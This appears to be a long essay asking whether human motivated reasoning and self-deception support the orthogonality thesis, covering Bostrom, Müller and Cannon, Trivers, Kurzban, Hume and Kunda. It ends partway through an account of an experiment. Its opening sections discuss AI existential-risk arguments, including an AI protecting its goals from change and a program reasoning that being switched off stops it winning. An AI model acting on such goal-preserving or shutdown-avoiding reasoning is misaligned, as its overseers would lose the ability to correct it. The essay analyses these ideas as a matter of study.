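# Motivated reasoning and self-deception as evidence on whether intelligence serves or revises its goals

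## The orthogonality thesis and why human reasoning is used to test it

People's wishes shape their beliefs through motivated reasoning and self-deception. People reason toward conclusions that suit them, and they often hide self-interested motives from themselves as well as from others. Both habits matter to a debate about artificial intelligence, over whether greater reasoning power changes what an agent wants or only helps the agent get it.

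The debate over whether intelligence serves or revises its goals centers on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Humans are the obvious test case because they reason well and have goals that other people can observe over a lifetime. The thesis gains some support if human reasoning mostly serves drives that people didn't acquire by reasoning, but it looks less secure if people can reason their way to different goals.

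### Two readings of the thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can be pictured as perpendicular axes on a graph, with each point representing an agent. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Such skill can be used for any goal, so a machine far more intelligent than any human could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

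Bostrom's definition also lets the thesis avoid an old dispute in ethics over whether there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them. He pointed out that even if there are, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

The strength of the thesis depends on how one reads the word "could". On the possibility reading, the thesis is only that such combinations of intelligence and goal can exist. Bostrom defended this version, writing in a footnote that the combinations are logically possible but not necessarily easy to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong likewise argued that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, but he expressly declined to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely as an agent develops.

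The tendency reading is the stronger claim that gains in intelligence do not, in practice, push an agent's goals in any particular direction. Someone could accept the possibility reading and reject this one. They could grant that a sand-counting genius might exist and still think that most minds become kinder, more curious or more alike as they become more intelligent. Loose wording makes the two readings easy to confuse. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis as roughly the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship, which fits either reading. The explanation that follows, that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular goal, needs only the possibility reading.

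Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis, close to the possibility reading, from a strong form, which holds that an agent needs no special flaw to keep a strange goal. If aliens paid people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. According to the strong form, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could reason at least as well as those people do. The strong form would be false if such an agent could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless the goal was.

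Human evidence can test the tendency reading better than the possibility reading. It can barely test the latter, because no discovery about people could show that a sand-counting superintelligence is impossible. But people differ in how well they reason and how much they reflect, and researchers can check whether those differences go with differences in what people want and do. Armstrong made a quick check of this sort by listing famous scientists, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and the amoral rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. He took the list as a hint that high intelligence does little to fix a person's ethics. The list does show that highly intelligent people can vary in their ethics, but a dozen or so hand-picked examples cannot show whether intelligence shifts the average. The examples are also all human, and Bostrom himself stressed that human minds form a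 small, tight cluster among all possible minds.

### Two kinds of intelligence, and four ways to keep a goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) brought human reflection into the debate as an objection to the argument that AI threatens the existence of humanity. The argument has two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Together they seem to support the conclusion, because nobody could control the machine and its intelligence would not make its goals benign.

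Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on its own, but they argue that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between the two. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it. They cite Bostrom's later definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind does not fix the argument, because the thesis would then hold for only one part of the mind in question.

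The argument has trouble if both premises refer to instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go already have this kind of intelligence to a superhuman degree, but they threaten no one's existence because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to think about the wider world and work out, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But a system that can reason that far beyond its task already has something close to general intelligence. It seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon to suppose that it could think about the off switch but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

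So try general intelligence in both premises. Now the orthogonality thesis comes into doubt, because humans, the model for general intelligence, can reflect on their goals. A defender has to explain why a generally intelligent agent would keep whatever goal it began with. Müller and Cannon consider four explanations:

1. The agent cannot reflect on its goals.
2. The agent can reflect on them but does not.
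3. The agent reflects but never revises its goals as a result.
4. The agent reflects and revises but does not act on the revision.

Müller and Cannon answer all four by appealing to the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. Someone raised with the goal of counting sand could think it over and give it up. They conclude that the argument for existential risk, as it stands, is unsound. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) disputes this conclusion, arguing that all intelligence is instrumental.

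Defenders of the thesis had partly answered the objection before it appeared. Bostrom argued that an agent with a final goal has a reason to protect that goal from change, because if it still wants paperclips next year, there will be more paperclips. An agent that reflects on its goals and never revises them may therefore be reasoning well. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds that moral understanding is different from moral motivation, so a machine could write excellent ethics papers without wanting to act on them.

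Some people do seem to revise their goals. Dung suggests that one could count only basic biological drives as final goals in humans. People do not revise their goal of eating or breathing, and on this proposal the goals they do revise were never final. Hunger strikers fit the proposal reasonably well, since they override the drive to eat without losing it. But if "final" just means "never changes", then no case of human revision could count against the thesis, and human constancy could not count for it. To give the proposal some content, one needs evidence about whether the drives merely persist while people think or also determine what they end up thinking.

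### One decision and five terms

An example will help distinguish the terms used in that evidence. Ruth, a hospital administrator, has been offered a job as director of a larger hospital. It is four hours away from her widowed father, who has begun to forget things.

Her wish for the title comes from an evolved drive, a motive that natural selection built into humans, such as the desire for status, food, sex or the welfare of kin. An evolved drive is distinct from reproductive success, the outcome that explains why the drive exists. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, illustrates the difference with an animal that spits out a bitter berry. The bad taste protects the animal from poisoning, so it needs no goal of surviving or leaving offspring. Likewise, Ruth can want to be a director without wanting descendants. Her concern for her father is also an evolved drive, so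 if it outweighed her wish for the title, that would not by itself mean that reason had overcome instinct.

She takes a weekend to decide. She lists the considerations on each side and asks herself what she owes to a parent. This is reflection, which is deliberate, conscious reasoning about what to believe, value or do.

The same weekend, she looks up home-care services, finds a reassuring report and stops reading. When a neighbour mentions that her father left the stove on, she wonders whether the neighbour is exaggerating. This is motivated reasoning, because her wish to reach a particular conclusion is biasing her thinking. Motivated reasoning can still reach a true conclusion. The home-care service may be excellent, and the neighbour may be exaggerating.

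Rationalization is giving reasons for a choice or judgment that those reasons did not produce. On Monday she tells her brother that she is taking the post because the higher salary will pay for better care. It will, but she had decided when she heard the word "director", and she would have taken the post without the raise. The reasons given can be good. The mistake is claiming or implying that they led to the choice.

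A month later she sincerely believes that her father is managing well, though he isn't, and she has not rung the doctor who could tell her otherwise. This is self-deception, which means holding a favourable false belief, or avoiding an unwelcome true one, because of a motive rather than the evidence. If she knew the truth and told her brother something else, she would be lying to him rather than deceiving herself.

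### How motivated reasoning weakens the reply

Ruth would say that she examined her priorities that weekend and reached a decision, and Müller and Cannon appeal to just this sort of episode. But if the description above is right, she examined only a list of considerations already biased by her wish for status, and never the wish itself. She is then an agent who can reflect on a goal and doesn't, although she believes she did. If she had questioned the wish directly and argued her way back to the title, she would be an agent who reflects on her goals but never revises them. If she had resolved to put family first and signed the contract anyway, she would have revised her goals without acting on the revision. So the more human reflection resembles Ruth's, the fewer clear cases there are of people who reflect, revise and act.

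A person who seems to have revised a goal may only have changed her beliefs about what her goals are. Bostrom makes this distinction, and notes that people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. He adds that people's beliefs about their goals may need to change as their needs for self-presentation change. Someone who announces that money no longer matters to her may have stopped wanting it, or she may want it as much as ever and have found a more flattering way to describe that desire. But Bostrom grants that goals do sometimes change. For example, a person who cares little for children may decide to have a child, foreseeing that she will come to value the child for its own sake.

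Motivated reasoning gives the orthogonality thesis only limited support, for two reasons. First, Müller and Cannon need to show only that intelligent agents sometimes revise their goals. A few authentic cases would show that general intelligence does not rule this out, however much rationalization surrounds them, so motivated reasoning counts only against the stronger claim that reflection usually or reliably improves what people want. Second, the paperclip maker that Arbital describes keeps its goal while seeing it clearly, whereas Ruth keeps hers because she avoids examining it. If human drives survive reasoning only where people avoid an honest view of them, that is poor support for the strong form of the thesis, on which a mind can keep its goals without such avoidance. It also suggests that a more clear-sighted reasoner might behave differently.

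### Four questions of fact

Researchers disagree about how common Ruth's kind of weekend is and what it shows about reasoning. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that moral reasoning mostly justifies judgments people have already made. Some researchers think that reasoning evolved for argument between people, and others think that reflection can correct the drives it starts from. These views differ on four points that evidence can address.

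A person may gain from a belief without holding it because of the gain. Suppose Ruth gains by believing that her father is well, and she does believe it. Perhaps she last visited on one of his good days, and anyone who had made the same visit would agree with her. To show that a motive caused the belief, an experimenter has to vary what people stand to gain while giving everyone the same information.

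A moral verdict can come before its reasons without being selfish, so the order in which people judge and reason is a separate question from whether they judge selfishly. Ruth might feel at once that leaving would be wrong and only afterwards find the words to explain why. If verdicts normally come first, the reasons people give are a poor guide to how they judge, and better reasons would seldom change their judgments. Reasoning could change what people value if reasons often come first.

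The question closest to the tendency reading is whether ability increases bias. A cleverer Ruth could build a better case for the job, but she could also see through it sooner. If the ablest reasoners are the most biased, greater intelligence mainly makes people better at arguing for what they already want. If they are the least biased, it at least moves people toward a more accurate view of their own motives, though they might still go on wanting the same things.

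Finally, honest reflection might not change conduct. Ruth could sincerely conclude that her father needs her nearby and still move away. Even if she stayed, an observer would not know whether her wish for status had weakened or had only been outweighed by another drive this time. Her later choices would be better evidence, especially if she were offered another title when her father no longer needed her.

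## The view that self-deception evolved to help people persuade others

In a few lines of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. He reasoned that if deceit is basic to animal communication, natural selection will favour animals that can spot it. An animal that knows it is deceiving may then give itself away by showing signs of that knowledge. Selection should therefore also favour some self-deception, which keeps the incriminating facts and motives unconscious. Trivers added that it was naive to expect evolution always to produce nervous systems with more accurate pictures of the world.

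People's beliefs guide their own actions, but they also show in the face and voice, and other people react to them. If enough depends on that reaction, a false belief can be worth having even though it sometimes leads its holder to make mistakes. The naive view that evolution should weed out false beliefs is appealing because such beliefs can be deadly, as when a hare is wrong about foxes, but it leaves out the effect that human beliefs have on other people.

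Trivers returned to the idea over the following decades and stated it most fully with the psychologist William von Hippel. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) sets out what a self-deceiver gains, how people deceive themselves, and how the theory differs from older ones in psychology. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with commentaries from other researchers and a reply.

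### What a sincere speaker gains

Suppose Ruth, the hospital administrator who wants a director's job four hours away, needs her brother to take over the visits to their father. He will agree if he thinks their father is managing well and that she is leaving for the salary. She could lie to him about both.

If Ruth lies to him, she may be nervous, and trying to hide her nerves may make her sound stiff or rehearsed. She has nothing to hide if she believes what she is telling him. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that self-deception evolved mainly because it lets people avoid the cues that give conscious deception away.

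Lying also takes mental effort. Ruth has to keep both the true story and the false one in mind, check each new remark against what she has already told her brother, and watch his reactions. That leaves her less attention for being persuasive than if she believed the false story and could say what she thought.

If Ruth's brother finds out the truth, he will probably be angrier about a lie than about a mistake. People commonly punish intended harm more than accidental harm, as courts do when they distinguish murder from manslaughter. If Ruth believed that their father was well, she can truthfully say that she was mistaken.

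Von Hippel and Trivers also proposed that self-deception can benefit people even when they have no particular lie to tell. People who overrate themselves appear more confident than is warranted, and confidence brings social rewards. A hiring committee cannot directly observe how good a director Ruth would be, so it will judge her partly by how good she seems to think she would be.

### An illustration with numbers

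A toy model shows when these gains would be worth a false belief. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let a conscious lie succeed with probability *p*, and let the same falsehood succeed with probability *q* if the speaker believes it. Success gains the speaker *B*, and detection loses her *L*. The false belief also costs her *C*, because she will sometimes act on it. The average payoffs are then:

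- conscious lie: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- believed falsehood: *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *C*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (*q* − *p*)(*B* + *L*) − *C*. Self-deception therefore pays better than lying when

(*q* − *p*)(*B* + *L*) > *C*.

If *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.8, *B* = 10 and *L* = 5, the left side is 0.2 × 15 = 3, so self-deception is better than lying if the harm from the false belief is 2, but not if it is 4. The lie is worth 4 on average in both cases, while the believed falsehood is worth 5 when the harm is 2 and 3 when it is 4.

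The formula covers only the gain from being more convincing. The saving in mental effort can be subtracted from *C*. To account for milder punishment, the formula needs a separate, smaller loss for people who were sincerely wrong. If that loss is 2 instead of 5, believing the falsehood is worthwhile as long as *C* is below 3.6, instead of 3. It can be worthwhile even when sincerity makes a speaker no more convincing. With *p* and *q* both at 0.6, the lighter punishment alone gives an expected gain of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

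For the evolutionary claim, the gains and losses from self-deception must be understood as effects on reproductive success over many generations. Nobody needs to calculate them. A tendency to self-deception could spread because it increased reproductive success on average among human ancestors, and Ruth could inherit it even if it only harms her.

The model also shows why the harm from a false belief matters so much to the theory. If Ruth's father has a fire because nobody checked on him, the belief that helped her win her brother's cooperation has also done her serious harm. The harm would be smaller if she could hold the false belief only while she needed it and recover the truth afterwards, or if she limited it to matters on which she rarely has to act.

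### Do listeners catch enough lies?

The basic formula depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, and there is good reason to doubt that the gap is large. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which people judged whether someone was lying, and found that the judges were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) examined 158 possible cues to deception and found that most were weakly related to lying or not related at all. If liars rarely give themselves away, selection for sincerity would have been weak. In the toy model with *C* = 2, self-deception stops being advantageous once conscious lies succeed more than about two-thirds of the time.

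Von Hippel and Trivers argued that such experiments understate how well people detect lies in ordinary life. The liars usually have little at stake and so little reason to be nervous. The judges often don't know the liars and often can't question them. Ruth's brother has known her since childhood and can ask when she last spoke to the doctor. Human ancestors lived in small groups, so they would mostly have been lying to people who knew them and could question them.

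This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it does not show that people who know each other are good at reading faces. Park and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had discovered a lie in their own lives. Most had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the lie. Very few had detected it from how the liar spoke or behaved. Believing the lie would not have protected those liars from discovery, because other people or physical evidence would expose a sincere falsehood just as quickly, but it could have softened their punishment. If most lies are discovered this way, the theory should perhaps put more weight on milder punishment and less on hiding nervousness.

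People could also be poor at detecting lies because self-deception works. Listeners may have become good at spotting liars, and speakers may then have evolved to believe what they said. But then low detection rates cannot count as evidence against the theory, even though high rates would have counted in its favour. The argument needs independent evidence that sincere speakers persuade better than liars who have the same information.

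In his commentary, the evolutionary psychologist Steven Gangestad pointed out that selection would also act on listeners, who should evolve to resist confidence inflated by self-deception. If every candidate for a job overrates herself, a sensible committee will mark them all down. Overrating oneself then helps less, but a candidate who sees herself accurately may do worse than before, because the committee marks her down too. The result could be a stable level of exaggeration from which nobody benefits much.

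### How people keep the truth out

Von Hippel and Trivers described several ways people can acquire and keep false beliefs that benefit them. Most are ordinary steps in thinking with a bias added.

The simplest form of self-deception is biased search, as when Ruth stopped reading after one reassuring report on home care. Everything she read may be true, but her decision to stop was biased, because she might have read on if the report had been worrying. People can also bias a search by choosing whom to ask. Ruth is more likely to hear good news from her father than from his doctor.

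When unwelcome information reaches her anyway, she can interpret it in a way that suits her. She looks for reasons to doubt the neighbour who mentioned the stove, though she did not ask who had paid for the reassuring report. It is reasonable to question both sources, but she is biased because she questions only the one whose information she doesn't want to believe.

People can also deceive themselves by misremembering the past. Conway and Ross (1984), whose study von Hippel and Trivers cite, compared students who took a study skills course with students on the waiting list. Those who took the course later remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time. This let them believe that they had improved, although their grades had not. Ruth could likewise remember her father as more forgetful last year than he was, which would make this year look like a recovery.

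This view also covers rationalization, because people can misjudge their own motives as well as the facts. Ruth's brother cannot easily check whether the salary or the title decided the matter, because motives leave less evidence than physical objects like a stove.

These methods explain how someone could come to hold a false belief, but not what happens to the true one if she already held it. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that the mind is divided, and they named three divisions that psychologists had already studied for other reasons: between conscious and unconscious memories, between conscious and unconscious attitudes, and between controlled and automatic processes. Ruth might be unable to recall an alarming phone call and still feel uneasy whenever the phone rings. She might sincerely regard her brother as her equal but interrupt him by habit. She might decide to ring the doctor but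 start on something else each evening without meaning to.

The evidence for such divisions is stronger than the evidence that they serve to deceive anyone. Hofmann and colleagues (2005) pooled studies that compared people's stated attitudes with their scores on the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words and pictures. The average correlation was only about 0.24, which may mean that people have attitudes they are unaware of, or that a quick sorting task measures attitudes imprecisely. Even if the attitudes are real, people could be unaware of them because conscious thought never had access to the process, just as it has no access to how the eyes judge distance.

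### How one mind can deceive itself

Self-deception seems paradoxical. To deceive her brother, Ruth must know something he does not. To deceive herself in the same way, she would have to both know it and not know it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Trivers's theory resolves the paradox, but only under strict conditions. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, proposed that real self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one systematically wrong. The part of the mind with the accurate version must also control what the other part learns. The inaccurate version serves to impress other people, while the accurate one keeps the person in touch with reality. Without the accurate version there is only an error, as with a thermostat that reads too low. Pinker asked, for instance, whether people who recognize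 a flattering picture as their own face have a more accurate one stored anywhere in the brain.

In *Reflections on self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) answered ten questions from the commentators, including whether self-deception needs two representations, and concluded that none required major changes to the theory. They did not accept that a person must have the truth stored somewhere. Someone can avoid the truth before learning it, as Ruth does by not ringing the doctor, even if she suspects that the news is bad.

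The disagreement is partly over how to use a word, but the two kinds of case have different consequences. If Ruth has an accurate picture of her father's condition somewhere in her mind, it can still guide her actions. She might have a spare key cut and a lawyer draw up a power of attorney while sincerely telling people that he is fine. If she merely stopped looking, she has nothing accurate to act on, and the false belief will do her more harm. In the toy model, Pinker's arrangement keeps *C* low, but a researcher has to show that the accurate picture exists.

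The evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban proposed a more radical solution, which was to reject the idea of a single self. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), he argued that the mind consists of many specialized modules that evolved for different jobs and do not share all their information. Optical illusions are a familiar example that no one finds paradoxical. A person who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer, because the visual system does not use that knowledge. In his commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, Kurzban accepted that being wrong can be a good social strategy, but he objected to both halves of the term "self-deception", since on his account there is no unified self to deceive or be deceived.

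Kurzban compared the conscious, talking part of the mind to a government press secretary. A press secretary explains other people's decisions, usually in the best light, and may do this better without knowing everything. For example, a press secretary who has never seen a damaging memo can honestly deny knowing about it. Similarly, the system that explains Ruth's decision to her brother may have played no part in making it and may have little information about it.

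The comparison illustrates the idea, but it does not show that anyone benefits from the press secretary's ignorance, which could simply result from poor communication within the office. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested in his commentary that the biases von Hippel and Trivers describe are side effects of, among other things, people's lack of access to their unconscious minds and a tendency to favour their own side when reasoning. He and Dan Sperber attribute that tendency to the use of reasoning in argument. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to find out whether people are especially ignorant of facts that would embarrass them. If Ruth knows as little about why she prefers blue curtains as about why she wants to be a director, her ignorance is probably not strategic.

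### Hidden motives in ordinary institutions

Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer, and the economist Robin Hanson took the idea further in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argued that in much of social life people pursue selfish ends while believing their motives are nobler. They explained this largely by social norms. Most groups disapprove of boasting, currying favour and competing openly for status, yet people who succeed at these things often do well. A person who can compete for status without noticing it gets the reward and avoids the disapproval.

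Simler and Hanson applied this to many areas, including education, medicine, charity, religion and politics. Students and teachers usually say the purpose of education is learning. But students are often pleased when a class is cancelled, and employers pay graduates considerably more than people who took almost all of the same courses but didn't finish the degree. Simler and Hanson concluded that much of education serves to show employers that a graduate is clever, diligent and willing to conform.

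Their examples suggest that an institution's official purpose is often a poor guide to what people do there. They are weaker evidence of self-deception. Many students will readily admit that they want the degree for the job, so they are not deceiving anyone. Others may believe in learning but feel lazy on the day of the cancelled class. The pay gap shows what employers reward, not what students privately want or what they hide from themselves. So the book makes hidden motives plausible over a wide range of behaviour, but it cannot show how much of that behaviour they explain.

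### Confidence without an audience

Many psychologists think that people flatter themselves for a simpler reason, to protect their self-esteem. Ruth may avoid the doctor only because bad news would hurt, and not because doing so helps her convince her brother.

Trivers's defenders reply that feeling good does not by itself help anyone survive or reproduce, a point made in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*. Natural selection can favour a pleasant feeling only because of what it leads people to do. This answers the claim that self-deception evolved *for* self-esteem. But people may still deceive themselves in order to feel good about themselves, just as they eat because they are hungry, even though eating evolved because it nourishes. Ruth could avoid bad news only because it hurts and still have inherited the habit from ancestors who were more persuasive because of it.

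A more awkward possibility for the persuasion theory is that self-deception has no function. Distress at bad news presumably evolved because it gets people to deal with the problem. But people can also relieve the distress by ignoring the news, as someone can take a painkiller and keep walking on a broken foot. Self-deception would then be a misuse of a useful system, and could be explained without an audience. Evidence that people deceive themselves more when they have someone to convince, especially someone who is hard to fool, would favor the persuasion theory. Trivers, von Hippel and their colleagues did not publish an experimental test of the theory until about four decades after the foreword.

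Others suggest that people overrate themselves because optimism makes them try harder. Pinker has a strong argument against this. If someone keeps dressing too warmly, he could alter his thermometer to show 70 degrees when it is really 65, but he would do better to change his rule for when to put on a sweater. Altering the thermometer would also spoil his other decisions that depend on it. On a night when it is 30 degrees, it will read 35, and he will leave his potted plants outside to freeze.

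The same goes for courage. Suppose a venture has a 35 percent chance of success and is worth trying. A person who acts only when she thinks the odds are better than 50 percent will have to overestimate the chance, believing it is, say, 70 percent. A person who acts whenever she thinks the odds are better than 30 percent can judge the chance accurately and still go ahead. Pinker saw no reason for evolution to favor the design that requires a false belief. He thinks this argument doesn't count against Trivers's theory when there is an audience, because the audience responds to what a person seems to believe, and changing her threshold for acting would not affect that.

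The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler nevertheless built a model in which overconfidence helps individuals even with no audience to persuade. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2011, models a competition for resources between individuals who are unsure how strong their rivals are. In the published version, each of two contestants either claims a prize or leaves it. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both suffer losses, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each contestant makes a claim when he thinks he is the stronger, so one who overrates himself claims more often. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence gives the best results, and that populations tend to become overconfident, as long as the prize is large enough compared with the losses from fighting.

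A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A contestant would win only 40 percent of his fights, and his rival claims the prize half the time. The prize is worth 10 points, and each side loses 4 points in a fight, whoever wins. If he claims the prize, half the time he gets 10 points unopposed. The other half he has to fight, which is worth 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 0 points on average. Claiming is worth 5 points on average, and staying out is worth nothing. An accurate contestant who claimed only when he was likely to win a fight would miss this gain. If each side lost 20 points in a fight, claiming would be worth −3 points, so staying out would be better.

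In both Trivers's theory and Johnson and Fowler's model, a false belief can benefit its holder, but in different ways. Ruth benefits because her brother responds to her belief. In the model, the rival cannot observe how confident a contestant is, and the belief helps by getting the contestant to compete. The model is therefore open to Pinker's objection. A contestant could know that he would probably lose a fight and claim the prize anyway, because his rival may not turn up. The model assumes that contestants follow a fixed rule, claiming only when they think they are stronger, and overconfidence compensates for that rule's faults. It shows that bold behaviour can be beneficial, but showing that evolution would produce this behaviour through false belief also requires a reason why the rule itself could not evolve.

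Overconfidence can also do more harm than either account suggests if people remember it. Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. A new director who promises too much will meet the same board next year, and the board may trust her less than a colleague who promised little and delivered it.

### What the theory would imply for reflection

If Trivers is right, people reflecting on their own motives start from evidence that their drives have already influenced, as Ruth did during her weekend of deliberation. Trying harder to be sincere would not help her, because on this theory her sincerity makes the conclusion useful for persuading others.

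The theory also makes people's reports of changed goals harder to trust. Someone who announces that she has stopped caring about status may win trust and admiration for it, which gives her a motive to believe it whether or not it is true. Better evidence would come from what she does when nobody will know, or when living by her new values loses her the admiration they first brought.

If the theory is right, self-deception should be most common where other people's opinions matter a great deal and the facts are hard to check. It would not make all human reasoning untrustworthy. An engineer, for example, gains little by persuading people that a weak bridge is strong if she has to drive over it every day. But people's own motives meet both conditions, so reflection may be least reliable when it concerns final goals.

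A flattering belief can also change how someone lives. If Ruth has convinced her brother that she is a devoted daughter, he will expect her to visit their parents and will stop believing her if she never does. She may therefore have to act like a devoted daughter to keep him convinced. If she believes it herself, she may visit without thinking about her brother. An observer could then see a real change in her conduct, even though it began as self-promotion.

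The theory has two gaps as support for the tendency reading of the orthogonality thesis. First, it explains why people might not notice one of their own drives, but not whether they would keep the drive once they noticed it. Second, the pressure it describes to deceive oneself comes from living among people who reward trustworthy partners and punish liars. According to the theory, a reasoner that had never needed to persuade anyone would have no reason to hide its motives from itself, however intelligent it was.

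## The view that reasoning mostly justifies judgments already made

Trivers explained why people might hide a motive from themselves. Long before him, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reasoning cannot give anyone a motive. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," he wrote, counting desires and aversions as well as emotions among the passions. Psychologists have since used experiments to argue for something similar, that people often reach a judgment first and then use reasoning to defend it.

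### Hume on reason and passion

Hume thought reasoning either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers what causes what. He thought neither moves anyone to act unless they already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. Ruth, the hospital administrator, can work out a director's salary to the penny, but she cares about the figure only because she wants something the money would bring.

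Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and if reason could produce one, it could also have moved people by itself. So when people describe a struggle between reason and desire, the conflict is really between two passions. They mistake calm passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, for reasoning because these usually cause so little agitation. If Ruth thinks for a weekend and decides to stay near her father, Hume would say that a calm affection has prevailed over a more violent ambition.

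Hume also held that a passion cannot be false, because it doesn't represent anything. Being angry is a state, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. People may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that will not work, but then the mistake is in the belief. This is why he could say that it is not against reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

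Anyone who accepts this has little reason to think that a sand-counting superintelligence is impossible. Bostrom wrote that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume's theory of motivation, although the thesis does not presuppose that theory. But experiments can hardly test Hume's claim, because he would count whatever finally moved Ruth as a passion, however she came to have it. The claim is also compatible with people's passions changing.

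Hume thought that a passion gives way as soon as someone sees that it rests on a mistake. A man who longs for a fruit stops wanting it once he is convinced that it tastes bad. But over Ruth's weekend, her wish for the title influenced what she found out about her father. Explaining that takes an account of how desires affect beliefs, and Hume did not say that passions distort people's reasoning.

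### How people reach the conclusions they want

Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wish affects the conclusion by influencing which memories, rules and evidence they use. They feel objective because they do not realize that they would have used different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion.

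Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) showed this with memories. They led some students to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. When asked for memories bearing on the trait, the first group recalled more introverted behaviour than the second. In another experiment, students led to favour introversion were also quicker to recall introverted behaviour. The researchers then tried a similar manipulation on people they had already identified as extraverts or introverts. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was beneficial, but the extraverts' ratings were always considerably higher than the introverts'. People's wishes changed their self-image only within the limits of what they knew about themselves.

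People can also be selective about which rules they reason with. Ginossar and Trope (1987) gave people a problem in which a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. People usually ignore how common green cars are when they estimate whether the witness is right. But those who answered as if they were the lawyer for the green car company did take this into account, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Kunda saw that the "lawyers" may have searched for a rule that helped their side, or they may have thought harder and found a good rule that happened to help.

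Her own study of evidence (1987) was better at separating wishes from prior beliefs. People read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they should have if heavy consumers simply started with a better opinion of caffeine. Women also showed no difference when the article described the risk as minor.

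Klein and Kunda (1989) randomly assigned participants to expect a man to be either their partner or their opponent in a quiz. Participants saw him get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Future opponents thought less of his ability than future partners did. They also thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it. Still, future opponents rated him above average, since they had seen his score.

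Kunda suggested that a wish may determine only which question people ask. Ruth asks whether her father can manage, and remembers the days when he cooked for himself. If she had asked whether he was in danger, she might have remembered the stove. People tend to look for examples that fit the idea they are testing, even when they don't care about the answer, so asking a hopeful question can lead them to the answer they want without any further bias.

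If Kunda is right about this, people can correct some of the bias by asking a different question. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that telling people to be objective did not reduce their tendency to judge research more harshly when it contradicted their views. The bias disappeared when people considered how they would have judged the same study if it had produced the opposite result. Kunda left open whether motivation does more than determine which question people ask. For example, it might keep someone asking hopeful questions until one gets the answer she wants.

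She also reviewed evidence that people reason more carefully when they want to be accurate. In several experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions. But she suspected that someone who wants both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion may put the extra effort into defending that conclusion.

### A test for an enzyme deficiency

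In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez measured how much evidence people want before they accept a conclusion. In their first experiment, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, expecting to work closely with the one they chose. When one student was dislikable, participants needed less information to decide that he was less intelligent than to decide that he was more intelligent. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted by Decision Science News, described people who disliked the student as turning over a few cards about him and then stopping.

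The better-known experiment used a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students put saliva on a strip of paper and watched for a change in colour, but the strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Students who had been told that a change meant they were healthy therefore got bad news, while those told that it meant they had the deficiency got good news.

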